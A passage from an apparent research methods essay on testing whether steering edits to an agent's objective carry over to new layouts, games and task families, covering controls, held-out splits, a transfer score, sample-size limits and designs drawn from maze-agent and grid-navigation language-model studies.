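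Testing an edit at a fixed strength can make it look worse than it is, because some edits only need a higher strength to work in a new setting. Researchers can allow for this by deciding in advance either on a rule, such as scaling the strength to the size of the activations, or on several strengths, all of which they report. They shouldn't pick the best strength after seeing the results.

They also need controls. A random direction of the same length as the steering vector shows how much any disturbance of that size changes behaviour. A stricter control reuses the vector's example pairs but randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. *SteerCheck* (2026) warns that sign-randomised directions can keep some alignment with the target.

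Flipping signs cancels the shared part of the differences no faster than it cancels the noise. Suppose each pair's difference has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the steering vector, roughly the value for the easiest datasets in Braun's thesis. The flipped average, scaled back to full length, will then typically have a similarity of about 0.4 or -0.4 with the steering vector, however many pairs there are. So the control may produce part of the intended effect and make a working edit look less specific than it is.

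### Split by whole groups and order them by distance

The researchers should assign whole layouts either to the test set or to the other half of the data. If they record 1,000 situations, 20 from each of 50 layouts, and put a random half in the test set, every layout will almost certainly appear in both halves, and the test won't show whether the edited objective holds in new layouts. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates layouts this way for ordinary training, with agents that learn on one or a few layouts and then face unseen ones. Prompts should be split by template, because "Would you lie to a friend?" and "Would you lie to a colleague?" are nearly the same question.

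The same goes for task families, and one held-out family isn't enough. *EnvHarness* (2026) reshapes training environments so that agents learn more general skills. It tested those skills on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, by holding out one of six task types at a time. Compared with skills from the original environments, the new skills raised success by 16.4 points on cleaning tasks and lowered it by 8.7 points on heating tasks. The average gain was 3.1 points, so holding out only cleaning or only heating would have given the wrong impression.

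A test situation can also be new but still close to the training ones. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent trained only on goals on the black squares of a chessboard. A goal on a white square is new to the agent, but it may reach it by blending what it learned for the neighbouring squares. The paper instead places test goals and obstacles towards the edges of the map, so that they overlap less with the training ones.

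For the gem agent, the order might be:

| Step | Test | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The thirty discovery layouts | Nothing |
| 1 | New starting squares in those layouts | The agent's position |
| 2 | New layouts of the same size | The walls |
| 3 | Larger layouts, with gems in corners where no discovery gem lay | The walls, the scale and the gem's position |
| 4 | Layouts with the gem in a locked room | The steps needed |
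| 5 | Several other games that the agent plays | The rules |

Khayatan and colleagues note that most tests of steering on LIBERO, the set of robot tasks they use, only try new starting positions, which is step 1.

In every test, the old target, the new target, and other simple rules that fit the discovery set, such as "go up", should call for different moves. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives a general proof that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralization. The same ambiguity in a test would hide the failure.

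### Separate a wrong target from a lost skill

Suppose the edited agent reaches the gem first in only 20 of 100 trials in another game. Here are two ways that could happen:

| | Gem first | Coin first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 20 | 72 | 8 |
| Agent Q | 20 | 9 | 71 |

Agent P still plays well but pursues the old target, so the edit didn't carry over. Agent Q reaches almost nothing, so the edit probably damaged its ability to play. A success rate alone wouldn't distinguish these two failures.

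Abdel Sadek and colleagues made two extra measurements to support their claim that their mice had learned the wrong goal. The mice scored well on levels where the cheese was in its usual corner, so that both goals led to the same place. The researchers also calculated how well the mice would have scored if the corner had been the real goal, using levels where the two goals led to different places. That score rose as the true score fell. These results show that the mice kept their skills and used them to reach the corner.

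Researchers testing the gem edit can do the same with levels in which the gem and the coin lie side by side at the end of one corridor. If the edited agent can't reach either, the problem is skill. They should also test it in levels with only a coin and levels with only a gem, because an agent that reaches neither object may be unable to find its way or may be pursuing something else.

### Calculate the transfer score

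The transfer score is

*T* = (*E* − *U*) / (*R* − *U*)

where *U* is the success rate of the unedited agent, *E* is that of the edited agent, and *R* is a reference for what the setting allows. All three come from the same test situations. A score of 0 means the edit did nothing, 1 means that it did as much as the reference, and a negative score means that it moved the agent the wrong way.

For the gem agent, the researchers can get *R* by swapping the coin and the gem and running the unedited agent. The rate at which it now reaches the coin first shows how often it can get to that spot when its target is there. These invented numbers show how the calculation works:

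| Setting | Unedited | Edited | Reference | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery layouts | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70/0.80 = 0.88 |
| New layouts | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40/0.80 = 0.50 |
| New task family | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.08/0.58 = 0.14 |

In the new family, the unedited agent reaches its own target only 70% of the time, so it would be unfair to expect 80% from the edited one. If the unedited rate were not subtracted, the score would be 0.20/0.70 = 0.29, twice the true score, because it would credit the edit with gems that the agent reaches without it.

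The original edit can also be scored against a fresh edit made inside the new family with the same method. If the fresh edit reaches a success rate of 0.25, the original edit scores 0.08/0.13, or about 0.62. It carried over fairly well compared with what the method can do there, but the agent still ignores most gems. Relative steerability makes only this second comparison. Reporting both scores shows whether the edit or the whole method is failing.

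If *R* is close to *U*, the score is unstable and should be left out, as Tan and colleagues did with settings that hardly responded to any vector. Researchers should always publish the three rates next to the score.

The score is also imprecise. With 100 independent trials for each rate in the new family, the gap of 0.08 between the edited and unedited agents has a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.18. The transfer score could therefore range from −0.04 to 0.31, even if *R* were known exactly. Running all three conditions in the same layouts helps because it removes chance differences between the layouts each one gets.

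### How many tests are enough

Suppose the edited agent goes to the gem in all of 100 independent new layouts. If its true failure rate were *p*, it would pass every test with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.03. So even a perfect result can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 layouts without a failure. The layouts must be separate, since ten starting squares in each of ten layouts are closer to ten tests than to a hundred.

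The same formula gives a much weaker guarantee for task families. If an edit works on a thousand prompts from five families, the sample size for predicting a sixth family is five. With 5 in place of 100, the formula gives a limit of 45%, so the edit could still fail on nearly half of all families. Even that limit assumes the researchers picked the five at random, but they usually pick families that are convenient to test.

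*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, draws this distinction for ordinary benchmarks. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the set, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the broader population of similar questions. Evaluators have to calculate the two differently. The report uses mixed models, a kind of regression that can split the variation in scores into its sources.

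An example shows why this matters. Suppose an edit's transfer scores in five families average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.30 between families, and each family has so many prompts that its own score is almost exact. The usual formula for a 95% prediction about a sixth family gives

0.50 ± 2.78 × 0.30 × √(1 + 1/5) = 0.50 ± 0.91

which is wider than the whole range from no transfer to complete transfer. Another thousand prompts from the same five families wouldn't narrow it. Fifteen more families would narrow the uncertainty about the average from ±0.37 to ±0.14, though the score in any one new family would still be hard to predict.

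### A design from maze agents

Two studies from 2026 already contain most of what such a test needs. Brown and Young trained agents on mazes of 8 by 8 squares, generating a new maze for every episode. The goal object had one of three colours and one of four shapes, giving 12 possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps, then trained a copy of each agent on each of 8 second goals. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two.

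For the tests, Brown and Young added a fourth colour and two more shapes, making 24 objects and 276 pairings. In 210 of the pairings, at least one object had a colour or shape that had never been part of a goal. Each agent had 100 episodes per pairing, or 27,600 in all. They recorded which object the agent reached first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

They turned the counts into a score for each object, using the Elo system from chess. An object with 400 more points than another is ten times as likely to be the one the agent reaches. They included "no object" as a competitor and set its score to zero, so an object's score shows whether the agent pursues it at all, as well as how it ranks against others.

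The held-out part of this analysis is weaker than the tests themselves. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairings and predicted the rest, so each object in a held-out pairing had probably appeared in about 17 of the pairings used to calculate the scores. The test therefore doesn't show that one could predict an agent's response to an object missing from the data.

A later part of the study uses a stricter test. They built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone, with 57 parameters shared by all agents. They fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, then used it to predict the preferences of agents with two. The KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones exactly, was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing that every outcome was equally likely. This test holds out a whole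 kind of training history, much like holding out a task family.

Brown and Young also compare their model with guessing and with the best possible model that gives each object one score per agent. On the full data, which added agents trained with a distracting object, the error was 0.368 for guessing, 0.151 for their model, and 0.092 for the best possible model. Their model therefore achieved (0.368 − 0.151)/(0.368 − 0.092), or about 79%, of the possible improvement over guessing. The transfer score is calculated the same way.

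The study contains no edit, so researchers would have to add one. They could take the agent trained on blue diamonds, find an edit towards red crosses using thirty mazes that contain both objects, freeze it, and run all 276 pairings of objects to see what the edit changed. If the edited agent prefers a blue cross to a red ring, the edit made it seek crosses rather than red objects. This could well happen, because Brown and Young found that shape usually guided their agents more than colour, and that crosses attracted them most.

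They have also trained the agents needed for comparison. One learned to seek blue diamonds and then red crosses, and another learned only red crosses. The retrained agent may still be drawn to blue things and diamonds, so an edited agent could match it and still keep some of the old goal, unlike the agent that learned only red crosses. Comparing the edited agent with both would show how much of the old goal is left.

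Filling in the rest of the distance table would require new environments, because all the mazes have the same size and the same average share of walls, there are no locked doors, and there is only one game. Brown and Young also trained each agent with a single random seed, so repeating at least some of the training would show how much an edit's success depends on the seed.

### A design from a language model on a grid

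Arghal and colleagues provide the best way to change a layout without making it harder. They generated 300 grids, ten for each combination of five sizes (7-by-7 to 15-by-15) and six wall densities. The language model they studied, GPT-OSS-20B, attempted each grid ten times, and they compared every move with the best possible moves.

The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% with no inner walls to 67% with the most walls. An edit found on small grids could therefore look worse on large ones for reasons unrelated to the edit.

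Their altered grids avoid this problem. Reflecting or rotating a grid, exchanging its start and goal, or swapping its rows and columns preserves its size, wall density and shortest route length. None of these changes significantly affected success or accuracy (*p*-values from 0.18 to 0.95).

A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that two conditions are the same, particularly with few tests. Someone using this design on an edit should decide beforehand the largest drop that would be negligible, say 5 points, and then check that the whole interval for the drop lies below that.

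A task already in the study could also test portability. In 100 runs where a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the unedited model fetched the key and reached the goal every time, so a failure after an edit would be easy to interpret.

Arghal and colleagues also use an unusual method to distinguish a wrong target from a wrong representation of the environment. They trained a small network to decode, from the model's activations, how the model represents each square of the grid, then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal with a faulty map.

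This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A move that is wrong on the real map can be right on a faulty decoded map by chance, since two of the four directions are often equally good in open areas. Depending on grid size, 61–87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real one. The decoded map must therefore miss much of what guides the model. For an edited agent, a decoded map would be useful supporting evidence, but it would not replace levels where both targets lie in the same place.

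The study does include one small experiment with edits. Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal in a 7-by-7 grid, so that the best moves changed completely, and copied activations from one version to the other. To rule out lack of skill, they used only pairs in which the model had chosen correctly in both versions. Copying one layer never changed the move in 456 runs, while copying all layers always did. In 144 control runs, where the best move was the same in both versions, the move never changed.

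These copies were tested on the same pair of grids they came from, and they changed where the model located things, not its goal. To test an objective edit, researchers could keep the goal square as the target in the prompt and use the 7-by-7 grids to find an edit that makes the model head for the key. The reference would be an unedited model prompted to go to the key. Researchers could then apply the edit, unchanged, to altered versions of the grids used to find it, new grids of equal difficulty, larger grids, and several kinds of tasks outside grids, such as household tasks in which the model can fetch either of two objects. Every single-layer copy failed, which suggests that the edit would have to cover several layers.

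### What each view predicts

If all the agent's skills serve one target, and the edit rewrites that target, the transfer score should be about the same everywhere as in discovery. An edit that scored 0.88 on the thirty layouts should score about 0.88 behind locked doors and in other games, even though its raw success rate falls along with the reference. Most remaining failures should be ones the unedited agent also makes when it pursues a coin in the same place. The invented scores of 0.50 and 0.14 would count heavily against this view.

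If edits work only near the cases they came from, scores should drop sharply as the tests become less like those cases, and the agent should competently collect coins. An average can hide this pattern, because the score of 0.50 on new layouts could mean that the edit half works in every layout, or that it works fully in half of them and not at all in the rest. Separate habits, like those of toy agent B, should produce the second result, so the researchers should plot the scores for each layout and each family.

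To test whether a poor edit is to blame, researchers can make a new edit with data from three more games and apply it to games that supplied no data. If the agent has one target, the extra variety should give a cleaner edit that also works in the unused games. If it has a separate habit for each game, the new edit should work in the three added games and fail in the unused ones.

The view that an edit's reach depends on the behaviour and the data is compatible with almost any result from a single edit, so testing it requires several. The researchers could make ten edits towards different targets and, before testing them, record a forecast of which will carry over best. They could base the forecast on statistics such as how well the example pairs agree and how differently the unedited agent behaves in the two settings. If the view is right, the ten transfer scores should differ widely and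 fall in roughly the forecast order. With ten edits, the rank correlation between forecast and result would have to exceed about 0.65 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.
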